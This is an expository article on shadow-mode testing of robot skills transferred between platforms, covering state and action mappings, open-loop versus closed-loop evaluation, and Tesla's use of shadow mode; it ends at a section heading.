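# Shadow-mode testing of robot skills transferred between different platforms

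## What shadow mode is and what it is meant to show

Shadow mode is a way of testing a control program on a working machine without letting the program move it. The program receives the machine's live sensor readings and computes a command at every step, and a computer logs those commands. Another controller or a human operator controls the machine. Engineers also call this silent testing. They use it mainly before replacing one controller with another, because it exposes the new program to real conditions at little physical risk.

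One use of shadow mode is to test robot skills transferred between platforms. A skill is a program for one kind of task, such as placing a part, and is often a neural network trained on one robot. Engineers may want to transfer it from that robot (the source) to another (the target) with different joints, sensors and recorded variables. Translating between the two can introduce unforeseen errors, and running the skill in shadow mode on the target can reveal some of them before the skill moves anything. Few published studies test transfer and shadow mode together. Much of the evidence comes from automated driving and from research on scoring robot policies with recorded data, and applying either to a robot arm requires some argument.

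### A placing skill on two arms

In an invented example, a company trains a skill on arm A, which has seven joints and a force sensor at the wrist. The skill picks up a metal bracket, lowers it into a fixture until the wrist sensor registers contact, and opens the gripper. The company now wants to use the skill on arm B, at another station. Arm B has six joints and no force sensor. A scripted controller already places brackets there, moving the arm through fixed waypoints with a small correction from a camera. The script works well on most brackets but fails on those that arrive badly turned, so the company wants something better.

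The script is the *incumbent*, the controller currently in use. The transferred skill is the *candidate*, which includes the neural network and all the mappings that connect it to arm B. An error in a mapping therefore counts as an error of the candidate, even if the network worked perfectly on arm A.

At time step $t$, the arm and its surroundings are in a state $s_t$, which includes the joint angles and speeds, the position of the bracket, and the pressure of the fingers on it. A controller receives only an observation $o_t$, which on arm B consists of a camera image and the joint readings. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (Bista, 2026) traces many faults in learned controllers to this gap between state and observation, since the readings may be noisy or out of date, or their scaling may differ between training and use. The controller computes a command, called its action $a_t$, from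 the observation using a rule called its policy, $\pi$.

*FlowCorrect* (2026) defines these quantities in a typical way for a real manipulator. The observation is a point cloud of the workspace, plus the gripper's pose and whether it is open. The action is a target pose, which a low-level controller tracks, plus an instruction to open or close the gripper. The policy takes the last few observations and outputs a short sequence of future actions, often called a chunk.

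Write $\pi_I$ for the incumbent and $\pi_C$ for the candidate. Leaving out the history of past observations, the same moment yields two commands:

$$a^I_t = \pi_I(o_t), \qquad a^C_t = \pi_C(o_t).$$

A policy also determines which states the arm gets into. Over a thousand brackets the script takes arm B through a fairly narrow set of states, with the gripper near its waypoints and the bracket roughly level. If a placement lasts $T$ steps, the distribution of states that a policy $\pi$ visits is

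$$d_\pi(s) = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \Pr(s_t = s \mid \pi \text{ controls the arm}).$$

Here $d_I$ denotes the states that the incumbent visits, and $d_C$ denotes the states that the candidate would visit. The candidate might approach the fixture from the side, or hold brackets at angles that the script never produces. Then $d_C$ contains states that $d_I$ lacks, even though the arm, the station and the brackets are the same.

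### Open loop and closed loop

In closed-loop evaluation, a policy's outputs determine its next inputs. *XPolicyLab* (2026), a proposed standard for evaluating robot policies, describes this as a cycle: reset the scene, then observe, update the policy's record of observations, get an action, execute it, and observe again. Open-loop evaluation scores the actions a policy computes from its observations, but those actions do not affect what it observes next.

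Suppose that at each of twenty steps on arm B, the candidate commands a movement that ends 1 mm further left than the script's. Because the script is in control, the next camera image shows the gripper where the script put it, and the candidate starts again from there. The log contains twenty disagreements of 1 mm. If the candidate were in control, the offsets might add up, so that the bracket arrived 20 mm to the left and missed the fixture. Or the candidate might correct itself after two or three steps, once the image showed the gripper off course, and place the bracket well. The same open-loop log is compatible with both outcomes. The *state deviation* is the gap between the state that the incumbent has produced and the state that the candidate would have produced, and an open-loop test does not measure it.

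One advantage of open-loop tests, though, is that several programs can receive exactly the same inputs. *Characterization and Mitigation of Insufficiencies in Automated Driving Systems* (2024) used them for this reason to compare several automated-driving programs in a simulator. Each program's control over the car was disabled, and the same script drove the car straight ahead at a fixed throttle. If each program had steered for itself, each would soon have met different traffic, and a difference in output could have come from either the road or the program. The study also shows that a simulation can be open-loop.

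### How a shadow run works

For arm B, a shadow run goes through the following steps.

1. The camera and the joint sensors send each observation $o_t$ to the script and to the candidate at the same time.
2. Each computes a command, $a^I_t$ and $a^C_t$.
3. Only the script's command reaches the motors. The next state depends on $s_t$ and $a^I_t$, and $a^C_t$ has no influence on it.
4. A computer logs the observation, both commands and the time at which each arrived.
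5. After an agreed period, engineers study the log and decide whether to give the candidate some or all control of the arm. This decision is *promotion*.

The third step needs more than a software safeguard, since a stray message to a motor would turn the test into an unplanned live trial. *EDGAR* (2023) describes one solution, used in a research car for automated driving. In the car's "measurement driving" mode, the automation's sensors and computers run while an electronic separation cuts off every actuator interface. The team can then run its driving software in what it calls ghost mode. A robot cell could do the same by giving the candidate's computer no connection to the motor drives.

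The command a controller computes often differs from the one the machine carries out, because a safety layer may clip or replace it. Bista therefore advises logging both, and warns that a learner that treats the proposed action as the executed one will learn the wrong dynamics. In shadow mode, the two commands come from different controllers, so anyone who trains on the log as if the candidate's commands caused what followed will credit the candidate with placements that the script made.

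Commands are also harder to compare when the candidate policy outputs actions in chunks. In *XPolicyLab*'s scheme, the program on the robot's side determines how many actions of a chunk to execute before it requests a new one. Suppose the candidate computes eight actions from one image. The image is current only for the first action. By the eighth, the script has moved the arm seven times, so a difference between the two commands could come from the policies or from the candidate's outdated image. Engineers can request a new chunk at every step and score only its first action, but then they are testing the candidate under a schedule that it may not follow once it is in control.

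A shadow run can directly show whether the candidate computes its commands in time on arm B's own computer, whether those commands stay within the limits of the arm's six joints, and whether the mappings work with live readings. If a mapping reverses the sign of one joint, the log will probably show it within the first few placements. The run also shows how often the candidate departs from the script, and on which brackets. It does not directly show whether a departure is a mistake or an improvement, and the company hopes for departures on badly turned brackets, where the script fails.

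A promotion decision can also have more than two outcomes. *RoboLineage* (2026) describes a system that tracks successive robot policies and recommends whether to deploy, hold, roll back or collect more data, leaving consequential decisions to people. According to the paper, a policy with a high success rate may be unacceptable if its failures are unsafe or occur in critical scenes, while one with a lower rate may be useful if it fixes an important kind of failure. A shadow log records only the candidate's commands, not its successes or failures, so any failure profile drawn from it is an inference.

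### Other ways to test the candidate

The company can run other tests, which differ in where the inputs come from and what the candidate's commands can change.

| Test | Source of the inputs | Do the candidate's commands change later inputs? | Does arm B move? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replay of old logs | Recordings | No | No |
| Closed-loop simulation | A computer model of the arm and station | Yes, as the model predicts | No |
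| Shadow mode | Live sensors | No | Yes, under the script |
| Limited live trial | Live sensors | Yes | Yes, under the candidate, within set limits |

Replay and shadow mode are both open-loop, and a live run is no better than a recording for assessing state deviation. The live run adds everyday working conditions, such as late camera frames, a new batch of brackets, or a computer busy with other tasks. Replay is cheaper and repeatable, so engineers can correct a mapping and run the same thousand placements again within the hour.

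A recording can also be used to start a simulation, as Weber, Thiem and Konigorski (2021) propose for automated driving in *A Needle in a Haystack*. Their simulator replays recorded traffic until the automated car departs significantly from what the human driver did, and then replaces the recorded road users with software models that can react. From then on the simulation is closed-loop, and its result depends on the models. Weber and colleagues accept that validating the simulation is itself a problem. For arm B, the doubtful part of the simulation would be contact, meaning how a bracket slides and catches as it enters the fixture.

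In a limited live trial, the skill controls the real robot and responds to the physical results of its own actions. Similarly, the *EDGAR* car's software steers and brakes on public roads in autonomous mode, with limits on speed, acceleration and steering rate, and a safety driver who can override it. On arm B, the safeguards might be a slow speed, soft brackets and an operator at the stop button.

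Bista lists a common order for such tests: a simulator, a "digital twin" (a simulation that mirrors one particular real system), shadow mode, a "canary" release in which the new controller handles a small share of the work, and full operation behind guardrails. His examples are communication networks and drones. The order is plausible for robot arms too, but it doesn't specify how well a candidate must do at each stage before it moves to the next.

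### From software to vehicles

The idea is older in office computing than in robotics. Organisations replacing a computer system often run the old and new systems side by side, then switch the old one off once the new one meets agreed criteria. Microsoft's *Shadow Testing*, a page of engineering guidance, describes a stricter variant in which software engineers copy live user traffic to both the current version of a service and its intended successor. Users receive only the current version's responses, and engineers compare the two sets. Twitter built a tool for this purpose, Diffy, on the stated premise that engineers can treat two versions as equivalent if they return similar responses to a large and diverse enough set of requests.

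That premise suits a service in which each request is independent of the last answer. For example, a user looking up a train time will ask much the same thing whichever version replies. The premise suits a robot arm less well, because nearly every observation depends on the previous command. It also makes the old version the standard of correctness, which is reasonable when engineers want to rewrite a service without changing what it does, but the company with arm B wants the behavior to change.

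Developers of automated cars had a strong reason to borrow the method. Weber and colleagues note that a purely statistical proof of safety would take billions of test kilometres before launch. A silent system can gather experience while somebody else drives. Wang (2021) developed one such method at Darmstadt in *Silent Testing for Safety Validation of Automated Driving in Field Operation*, in which a virtual vehicle receives real sensor inputs but has no access to the real actuators.

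The term "shadow mode" is used loosely. *An Overview about Emerging Technologies of Autonomous Driving* (2023) describes Tesla's shadow mode mainly as a way to select useful data, and also applies the term to an offline procedure. Some reinforcement learning researchers use it for a training scheme in which the learner follows a conventional controller and sometimes acts itself.

In *Demonstration Calibrated Port-Hamiltonian Retuning for Manipulation Policies*, Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026) use "shadow mode" for a form of replay in robot manipulation. They feed recorded demonstrations to a fixed policy, pass its predicted actions through a learned model of the arm's motion and energy, and use the result to set how stiffly the arm's controller will follow the policy. None of the policy's actions reach a robot or a simulator. The replay was enough to choose the settings, but to measure their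 effect on success, they had to run the policy in closed loop. In those runs, average success on three sets of simulated tasks rose from 78.5% to 87.9% for policies trained on 20 demonstrations per task.

Shadow mode, in the strict sense that matters for promotion, means running a candidate skill on live inputs from the target platform without ever sending its commands to the actuators. This excludes replaying recorded data and letting a learner sometimes take over.

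Even after a faultless shadow run, the candidate skill has never placed a bracket on arm B. There are three views on what evidence should be required before it is given control. One is that, over enough live work, its commands should match the incumbent's closely enough, or its forecasts of what the incumbent's commands will do should match what happens closely enough. Another is that it should do well in a simulation that starts from the logged situations and plays out its commands. A third is that neither kind of evidence is sufficient, and the skill should be given control only after limited trials in which it moves the arm.

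## How a skill is carried to a robot with a different state space

The network behind the placing skill takes arm A's seven joint angles and force reading as input and outputs movements for seven joints, so it cannot run directly on arm B. The two arms have different *state spaces*, the sets of variables that describe a robot and its surroundings. To run the skill on arm B, the company has to convert arm B's readings into the inputs the network takes and convert the network's outputs into movements for arm B.

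Zhu, Dai and Celiktutan (2024), in *Cross Domain Policy Transfer with Effect Cycle-Consistency*, set out the chain in a general form. Let $y_t$ be the state of arm B in its own variables. A *state mapping* $G$ turns it into a state $x_t$ in arm A's variables. The source policy $\pi_A$ computes an action $a_t$ for arm A, and an *action mapping* $H$ turns that action into a command $u_t$ for arm B:

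$$x_t = G(y_t), \qquad a_t = \pi_A(x_t), \qquad u_t = H(x_t, a_t).$$

Suppose arm B's gripper is 30 mm above the fixture. $G$ computes seven joint angles that would put arm A's gripper at the same height, and fills in a force reading. The network outputs a movement that would lower arm A's gripper by 4 mm, and $H$ computes six joint targets that would lower arm B's gripper by 4 mm. A basic shadow log records only $u_t$, which it stores as the candidate's command $a^C_t$. Engineers who also log $x_t$ and $a_t$ can later find where in the chain an error arose.

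### When a mapping is sound

Let $T_A(x, a)$ be the state that follows when arm A takes action $a$ in state $x$, and let $T_B(y, u)$ be the same for arm B. The mappings are sound if acting and then translating gives the same result as translating and then acting:

$$G\big(T_B(y, u)\big) = T_A\big(G(y), a\big), \qquad \text{where } u = H(G(y), a).$$

In the example, both routes should end with arm A's description of a gripper 26 mm above the fixture. If someone has measured a link of arm B wrongly and $H$ lowers the gripper by 6 mm, the left side gives 24 mm and the right side 26 mm.

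*Cross-Domain Policy Transfer by Representation Alignment via Multi-Domain Behavioral Cloning* (Watahiki, Iwase and colleagues, 2024) uses a version of this condition in which both robots' states map to a third, shared process. It also requires the mappings to preserve reward, the score for doing the task. Without this requirement, a useless mapping can satisfy the condition. Suppose $G$ translated every state of arm B into the state in which arm A has finished and is holding still. The network would command no movement and arm B would stay where it was. The two routes would agree perfectly, but no bracket would reach the fixture.

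If the condition holds exactly at every step, a whole placement by arm B translates into one that arm A would have made under its own policy. Real mappings only come close. Suppose each step misses by at most $\varepsilon$, and arm A's motion under its policy multiplies a small difference between two states by at most $L$ per step. After $T$ steps, the gap between arm B's translated run and arm A's run is at most

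$$\varepsilon\,(1 + L + L^2 + \dots + L^{T-1}).$$

With $\varepsilon = 0.5$ mm and $L = 1$, the gap can reach 10 mm after twenty steps. If the policy corrects part of any error at each step, so that $L = 0.8$, the gap never exceeds 2.5 mm. A mapping that is accurate enough for one skill could therefore be too crude for another.

### Writing the mappings by hand or learning them

Engineers who know both arms can write much of $G$ and $H$ themselves. They can use geometry to calculate the pose of arm B's gripper from its six joint angles, or to find joint angles for a desired pose. Arm A is harder to handle because it has seven joints, while a gripper pose has only six degrees of freedom. It can usually hold its gripper still while its elbow swings, so many sets of seven angles fit one pose of arm B. If $G$ returns an elbow position that arm A never used in training, the network may respond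 badly to the unfamiliar input, even though the gripper pose is exact.

When the relation is too complicated to write down, a neural network can learn it from examples. The most informative examples are pairs of states, one from each robot, marked as equivalent. The company could collect some pairs by moving both grippers through the same 500 poses over identical fixtures. Pairs involving contact would be much harder to produce, because a bracket would have to catch on each fixture at the same angle and pressure.

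Zhu and colleagues consider paired recordings of the two robots too expensive for many real uses, so their five-step method learns from separate recordings of each robot.

1. A computer records each robot as it moves at random, without performing the task.
2. For each robot, a network learns an *inverse dynamics* model. From two successive states, it predicts the action that led from the first to the second.
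3. Two state mappings, $G$ and a mapping $F$ in the opposite direction, learn to produce states that a second network cannot distinguish from real ones. They also learn to make a round trip: a state translated to the other robot and back should return unchanged. This property is *cycle-consistency*.
4. The action mapping learns from effects. For a recorded step on the source robot from $x_t$ to $x_{t+1}$, $F$ translates both states, and the target's inverse model gives the command that would lead from one to the other. $H$ learns to output that command.
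5. Training alternates between the third and fourth steps. The same procedure also runs in reverse, and produces a mapping $P$ from target commands to source actions.

In the fourth step, training minimises

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{eff}}(F,H) = D_{\mathrm{KL}}\Big(T^{\text{inv}}_B\big(F(x_t), F(x_{t+1})\big)\,\Big\|\,H(x_t, a_t)\Big),$$

where $T^{\text{inv}}_B$ is the target's inverse model and $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far one probability distribution is from another. Zhu and colleagues call this *effect cycle-consistency*. They add it because round trips alone permit errors of timing. A mapping could exchange "just above the fixture" with "inside the fixture", undo the exchange on the way back, and score perfectly. An earlier method, dynamics cycle-consistency, dealt with timing by predicting the target's next state, but its prediction errors built up over long runs.

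The results are now mostly of historical interest. They all come from simulation and were better for swimming and walking bodies than for arms. A policy that scored 302 on a swimmer scored 207 on one with an extra link, compared with 54 for the earlier method. A reaching policy that scored 45.3 on a Jaco arm scored 11.3 on a Kinova3, compared with 8.5 for the earlier method. When a policy was transferred from a UR5e to a Panda, which also differ in their number of joints, its score fell from 46.0 to 7.3, compared with 6.9 for the earlier method. On the arms, the transferred policies therefore kept only about a quarter and a sixth of their original scores, and they beat the earlier method by less than the variation between runs.

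More data helped only up to a point. On one walking task, the score rose from 1,981 with 1,000 recorded trajectories to 2,308 with 10,000, then stopped improving. Zhu and colleagues attribute the plateau to the recordings, which came from a robot moving at random and so lacked the states that a skilled policy visits. The company would have a similar problem if it trained $G$ on logs of the script, which contain few states from successful placements of badly turned brackets.

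### Shared spaces and shared policies

Watahiki and colleagues train an encoder to map each robot's states into a common *latent space* rather than translate them into the other robot's states. The latent space is a set of learned variables with no fixed physical meaning. A common policy uses these variables to compute an abstract action, which a decoder turns into a command for the specific robot. All three parts first learn to imitate demonstrations of simple tasks on both robots. The common policy then learns a new task on the source robot alone, while the encoder and decoder stay fixed. After that, all three parts can run together on the target robot.

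Imitation alone can leave the two robots' states in separate regions of the latent space, so training also pulls the two distributions together. In a maze task with two very different bodies, Watahiki and colleagues found that forcing the distributions to become indistinguishable scattered states that belonged together. A gentler measure, which compares average similarities within and between the two distributions, preserved the structure better. They report that the approach does best where an exact translation is hard to find, as between robots of different shapes. It still needs demonstrations on the target robot, and the new task has to stay within the range of states that the demonstrations covered.

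The shared variables can also be visual. In *Learning Skills from Action-Free Videos*, Fang, Hung and colleagues (2025) learn skills from optical flow, the apparent movement of each pixel between video frames. A policy selects a sequence of skills, a decoder turns it into predicted flow, and a small final module converts the flow into robot actions. Only the final module has to learn which commands produce which movement, so most of the training needs no recorded actions. The bracket's flow could look much the same for arms A and B, although each arm's own moving links would also appear in the image.

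The simplest shared interface is the gripper. If a policy outputs a target pose for the gripper, as *FlowCorrect*'s does, arm B's own controller can find the joint angles and $H$ nearly disappears. The arms may still differ in reach, speed and finger shape. With enough data, one network can also learn to control several robots without a common format. *A Survey of Robot-Learning Techniques* (Jena, Wanaskar and colleagues, 2026) describes CrossFormer, a network trained on 900,000 trajectories from twenty kinds of robot, including arms, wheeled robots and quadrotors. It matched policies built for the individual robots without manual alignment of their observations or actions. That result concerns robots in the training data, so arm B would need its own recordings.

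Mirage adapts to an arm it wasn't trained on by editing the camera images. It masks out the target robot and paints in the source robot at the same pose, which amounts to a state mapping for images. RoboCat, which controls several kinds of robot, can adapt to a new task from as few as a hundred demonstrations.

A hundred demonstrations may be too few for some models, even without a change of robot. In *RESET*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2026) adapted the large general policy $\pi_{0.5}$ to eight simulated tabletop tasks, using 100 successful runs of each. It succeeded on 31% of new object layouts on average, while a smaller policy trained from scratch on the same runs reached 50%. Sun and colleagues suggest that $\pi_{0.5}$ may need more runs because of its size.

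### Programs that the target robot practises again

Sun and colleagues' system, RESET, transfers a task between robots and develops a separate control program for each one. A person demonstrates the task once on a two-armed robot called xTrainer. The system uses the recording to build a simulated copy of the scene and a test for success, which a person confirms. It replays the demonstration in the simulation to check that the objects move as they did in reality. A coding agent, a language model that writes and runs programs, then writes a control program and revises it after analysing its failures in the simulation. For another robot, the system reuses the simulated scene, the success test and the source robot's task plan. Engineers add a description of the new robot's body, its camera calibration and the contact points of its gripper, and the agent writes and revises a program for it in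 the same way.

Sun and colleagues also ran xTrainer's finished programs on the other robots without any further practice, which separates the benefit of the old code from the benefit of new practice.

| Robot | xTrainer's programs, unchanged (simulation) | After its own practice (simulation, average) | Successes on the real robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| xTrainer (source) | Not applicable | 97% | 73 of 80 |
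| Dual-arm Franka | Five of eight tasks at 94–100%, the rest at 0–24% | 96% | 76 of 80 |
| ARX LIFT2 | No success on any task | 80% | 61 of 80 |
| Unitree G1 humanoid | 18% on one task, none on the others | 77% | 13 of 40, on four tasks |

The number of joints was a poor predictor of what would transfer. LIFT2 has six-jointed arms like xTrainer's but could use none of xTrainer's programs unchanged, while the seven-jointed Franka arms could use most of them. After practice, 94.5% of the Franka's skill functions were identical to another robot's, whereas the humanoid's agent had written 86.7% of its functions from scratch. LIFT2 did not need even the task plan in the two tasks where Sun and colleagues withheld it, reaching 94% and 84% without the plan and 84% and 70% with it. The robots mainly shared the practice environment and the definition of success.

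An error in a shared practice scene can also pass to every robot. When Sun and colleagues lowered the simulated table by 2 cm, the first program for stacking cups happened to release at the right height and succeeded 98% of the time in practice, so the agent found nothing to fix. The final programs from three runs with the lowered table succeeded only 18–20% of the time in the correct scene. The check against the demonstration did flag the lowered table.

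*ASPIRE* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) transfers something looser still, written notes that it calls skills. Its coding agent repairs robot programs and, for each repair that works, records the symptom, when the repair applies, what to do, and sometimes a sketch of the code. In one experiment, the agent received notes from a simulated Franka arm while programming a real two-armed YAM station, which had a different body and different software commands. The agent could run and debug its programs on the real station, and the researchers then tested each finished program 20 times.

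The program for placing a bowl on a plate succeeded in all 20 trials both with and without the notes. With the notes, successes rose from 13 to 19 for lifting a soda can and from 0 to 11 for a drawer task. The notes also reduced the amount of text the language model processed, by nearly a factor of ten for the can. The experiment covers three skills that the researchers selected, and 20 trials of a finished program don't show how much the program would vary if the agent started again.

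In ASPIRE's experiment, unfinished versions of the candidate moved the real robot during debugging, so a shadow-mode test could not have come before the first movement. RESET's agent practises in simulation and its final program no longer changes, so engineers could run that program silently before letting it move the robot. However, RESET's programs proceed through stages, with checks on entry and exit. If such a program ran silently on arm B, it might finish its grasping stage and check whether the gripper held a bracket while the script was still moving toward one. The check would fail even though nothing was wrong with the program. Engineers would have to line up the program's stages with the script's before comparing commands.

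### Skill packages for sale or download

Some robot makers now distribute skills much as phone makers distribute apps. In December 2025, Unitree, the Chinese maker of the G1, announced a store where users can upload skills and install them with one click, according to eHangzhou's *Humanoid robots get an app store, lowering barrier to play, creativity* (2025). Accounts differ on which robots the store supports. Rambler's *Unitree открыла маркетплейс навыков для гуманоидов и робособак*, a Russian report, lists 24 actions at launch and four models, two humanoid and two four-legged. CnTechPost's *Unitree opens UniStore platform to accelerate humanoid robot app ecosystem* (2026) reports that when the store opened in May 2026, its website listed only the G1 as compatible, and the available actions included dancing and boxing.

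Jena and colleagues interpret Unitree's advertising as saying that a single skill can run on all four models. They object that a package tuned for one robot is not guaranteed to work on another without a shared action interface or some adaptation to each body. They also describe the packages as "static playback", meaning the robot repeats a fixed routine without adjusting to its surroundings. That is enough for a dance but not for placing brackets. Sun and colleagues replayed xTrainer's demonstrations on xTrainer itself, in simulation and with the objects moved, and the replay succeeded in 8% of cases. A placing skill sold as static playback would probably fail at a new station even on the same robot model.

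LimX, another Chinese firm, opened a skill store in November 2026. 智东西's *逐际动力最新发布技能商城，5分钟就能教会机器人新动作* (2026) reports that LimX's founder asked a robot on stage to hand him some water, which it could do only after he added a grasping skill through the store. This single demonstration showed a robot gaining a skill, but it did not show one skill working on several models. A buyer would also need to know who made a skill package and whether anyone had altered it.

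### Merged and missing variables on arm B

A state mapping can fail by merging states that need different actions. Suppose a feeder at arm A's station delivered every bracket within 90° of upright, so arm A's variables describe a bracket's angle only from −90° to 90°. At arm B's station, some brackets arrive the wrong way round. To fit arm A's range, $G$ maps brackets at 10° and 190° to the same state $x$. The network computes the same action $a$ for both, and since $H$ depends only on $x$ and $a$, arm B receives the same command, which puts one bracket into the fixture but jams the other.

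Retraining the network on these inputs cannot help, because they no longer contain the difference between the two brackets. The company has to change $G$ and give the network an input that distinguishes them. Watahiki and colleagues' decoder could still issue a different command for each bracket, since it also receives the robot's own untranslated state. But the common policy would still have selected one abstract action for both brackets, so the decoder would have to make a decision that the policy is meant to make.

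Merging two elbow positions of arm A into one state of arm B does no harm if the gripper should do the same thing in both positions.

A variable can also be missing altogether. Suppose the network opens the gripper once the wrist sensor reads 5 N. If $G$ fills in a constant zero on arm B, the network never receives a contact signal and keeps commanding the arm downward. A camera may not be able to replace the sensor, because a bracket touching the fixture can look the same as a bracket half a millimetre above it.

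Engineers might instead estimate the force from arm B's tracking error. When the bracket meets resistance, the gripper stays above its commanded height. If each millimetre of this lag corresponds to 2 N, the estimate reaches 5 N at 2.5 mm. Joint friction also causes lag, so at the script's speed the arm might lag by 1 mm in free air, which gives a false but harmless reading of 2 N. If the candidate lowered the arm faster and the lag grew to 2.5 mm, the estimate would reach 5 N in mid-air and the arm would drop the bracket. The shadow run would not reveal this problem, because every lag in its log comes from the script's slower descent. Engineers could check the estimate with a temporary force sensor under the fixture, but in a silent run they could check it only for the script's movements.

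### Finding the faulty part

Suppose the candidate's commands on some brackets end 8 mm too far left. The state mapping may have given the wrong position for the bracket, the policy may handle such brackets badly even on arm A, or the action mapping may have converted a good action wrongly. In a live run, the low-level controller might also fail to carry out a correct command. The final command alone isn't enough to tell which of these causes is responsible.

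Coding agents face the same difficulty, and experiments show how much intermediate records can help them. When Sun and colleagues told their agent only whether each attempt had succeeded, its programs for two tasks had success rates of 12% and 0% after eight rounds of revision. With images and a record of each stage's result and failure reason, the success rates reached 100% in three rounds and 98% in five. In one of Lu and colleagues' cases, a simulated robot repeatedly failed to pick up a radio. The records showed that it had located the radio correctly but its planner kept rejecting destinations too close to the table. The agent changed the direction of approach without changing the vision or grasping code.

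For a transferred skill, engineers can test the state mappings with round trips from either side:

$$e_B = \lVert y - F(G(y)) \rVert, \qquad e_A = \lVert x - G(F(x)) \rVert.$$

The first error shows where $G$ merges states. If $G$ gives the same result for $y_1$ and $y_2$, then $F$ can return only one state for both, so at least one of the two errors must be at least half the distance between $y_1$ and $y_2$. For brackets 180° apart, that is at least 90°. The second error, $e_A$, shows missing variables. $F$ drops the force reading because arm B has no place for it, and any failure of $G$ to restore it appears in $e_A$. Neither error alone shows whether the lost information matters to the task.

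Nor does a small round-trip error prove that the mappings are sound. If $G$ and $F$ both swap left and right while the action mappings do not, every state returns unchanged and every sideways command is wrong. A one-step dynamics check can find this fault. It takes a logged step of arm B, translates the command with $P$, and compares the result with the prediction of $\hat T_A$, a model of arm A:

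$$e_{\text{dyn}} = \big\lVert G(y_{t+1}) - \hat T_A\big(G(y_t), P(y_t, u_t)\big) \big\rVert.$$

When the script moves the gripper 4 mm left, the model $\hat T_A$ predicts a move to the left, but the translated state moves right. The check needs only commands that arm B has carried out, so the script's steps are enough. On live data, the check becomes a form of forecast match. Engineers should first test $\hat T_A$ on recordings from arm A, or they may blame the mappings for errors in the model.

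The one-step check can miss the merged brackets because a bracket at 190° moves just like one at 10° while the arm carries it through free air. The error may not appear until the wrong one reaches the fixture. The check also leaves $H$ largely untested, because arm B never executes the commands that $H$ produces in shadow mode. Engineers can apply $P$ to those commands and see whether this recovers the original actions, or try a few small movements on arm B with no bracket nearby.

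If the mappings pass, engineers can recreate the translated state on arm A and run the original skill there. If arm A also moves 8 mm too far left, the error comes from the policy.

A low-level controller can fail even when every command is correct. In Sun and colleagues' trials, a humanoid's programs succeeded in 84% of simulated attempts on four tasks but in only 13 of 40 attempts on the real robot. Sun and colleagues trace the gap to the humanoid's whole-body controller, which shifted the base whenever the arms moved, a shift the programs did not correct for. A silent run would have revealed the problem only if the incumbent had moved the arms in a similar way.

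## The case for promoting a skill once it matches the incumbent

Arm B's script places thousands of brackets a week, most of them correctly, and each of those placements can serve as a test case for the candidate. The candidate receives the same images and joint readings as the script and computes its own commands, but it doesn't control the arm. If its commands nearly match the script's through two weeks of production, it would probably have placed most of the same brackets correctly.

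A shadow-mode test uses real inputs. A simulation includes only the faults that somebody thought of, while a working station also has evening glare, oil on a bracket and late camera frames. *Governed Capability Evolution* (2026), a study of software upgrades for embodied agents (AI systems that control a body such as a robot), compared shadow mode with a sandbox, an isolated test environment. In each repetition of the experiment, shadow mode exposed 8 cases of unstable retrying and about 17 cases of "policy drift" that the sandbox had missed. Unstable retrying never appeared in the sandbox because it depended on live timing. The sandbox did catch every upgrade that had become worse at recovering from errors, and most of the stalls. The study concerns upgrades rather than transfers between robots, but a transferred skill is at least as likely to have timing faults.

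Disconnecting the candidate from the motor drives removes the direct physical risk. An indirect risk remains if both controllers share a computer, because the candidate's processing load could delay the incumbent script. The candidate should therefore run on its own computer.

The cases also take little extra work to collect. If arm B places a bracket every 20 seconds over two eight-hour shifts, it produces 2,880 cases a day from brackets the company was going to place anyway. A live trial of the same size would need somebody at the stop button for both shifts.

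### What Tesla claimed for shadow mode

Tesla is the best-known user of this argument. Its chief executive, Elon Musk, told Fortune (2015) that fully autonomous driving would first run in "shadow mode" to collect data on what would have happened if the car had been in control. He returned to the plan when Tesla began fitting a new computer to all its cars. *Tesla to build self-driving tech into all cars* (Chapman, 2016) reports that the system would record, without controlling the car, when it might have avoided or caused an accident. Musk hoped to show regulators a statistically significant amount of this data. "Then we are at a point where we can allow it to take action," he said.

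Teslarati's *Tesla pits human vs. computer while cars operate in ‘Shadow Mode’* describes the comparison behind this plan. The car logs when Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system, would have acted, and Tesla compares this with what the driver did. Engineers can more easily use such a log to find accidents the system would have prevented than accidents it would have caused. If a driver hits a stopped van and the log contains a command to brake hard two seconds earlier, the system would very likely have prevented or softened the crash. But if the system commands a turn toward a barrier while the driver goes straight on, there is no crash, and engineers learn of the danger only if they work out where the turn would have led.

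Tesla described the method to California's Department of Motor Vehicles in a letter for the 2017 reporting year, which Automotive Testing Technology International quoted at length in February 2018. Tesla said it runs features in the background "without actuating vehicle controls" and compares them with both the existing Autopilot and the way people actually drive. A new feature therefore had two incumbents, which might disagree with each other. Tesla said its fleet included hundreds of thousands of customers' cars and that it had data from billions of miles of driving. It also said it had tested no car in autonomous mode on California's public roads that year. The letter is a company's account of its own method, and the number of miles driven doesn't show how often new features' commands matched those of Autopilot or the drivers.

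In its letter for 2018, quoted by Electrek, Tesla used the term "shadow mode" for collecting data on road situations that it wanted for training. In another letter Electrek quotes, Tesla presented shadow mode as a test of how features will perform before customers receive them.

By 2019 Tesla was also using forecasts. At an investor presentation that April, its engineers explained how a network had learned to predict when a car in the next lane would cut in. CleanTechnica's *Tesla Autonomy Day* (2019) reports that the network ran in shadow mode before it had any control, and that Tesla switched it on once its engineers had confidence in it. Engineers can check this kind of forecast a few seconds later, because the other car either cuts in or stays in its lane. They can count both the cut-ins that the network missed and the ones it predicted wrongly, without judging whether the driver did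 the right thing. In another example, which appears in CleanTechnica's *Tesla Autonomy Day Video & Dozens Of Quotes* (2019), Musk said that the network predicts the course of a road beyond a bend that its cameras can't see past. Once the car has rounded the bend, its cameras can show whether the prediction was right.

Both forecasts are about things the car's own commands barely affect. The road beyond the bend is the same whoever is steering, and the other driver usually changes lanes for their own reasons. A network that predicts these things well while a person drives should also predict them fairly well when it drives. But on arm B, the bracket moves only because the gripper moves it, so a forecast made while the script controls the arm is weaker evidence about what would happen if the candidate controlled it.

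Tesla has also used shadow mode repeatedly on the same network. Dynamically Typed, summarising a 2021 talk by Andrej Karpathy, then Tesla's head of AI, reports that the training data for one Autopilot release went through the "shadow mode loop" seven times and ended up as a million ten-second videos. In each loop, engineers find the network's mistakes, add similar cases to the training data, retrain the network and run it silently again. For a promotion decision, the last round has to use new live inputs. Otherwise the network may score well because it has already trained on the test cases.

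Ashok Elluswamy, who later took over Tesla's AI work, still listed comparing "what the model predicted versus what actually happened" as one way to select training data in his 2025 talk *A Peek into Tesla's Autonomous Future*. He also warned that excellent open-loop results may not translate into good driving.

### A full test on arm B
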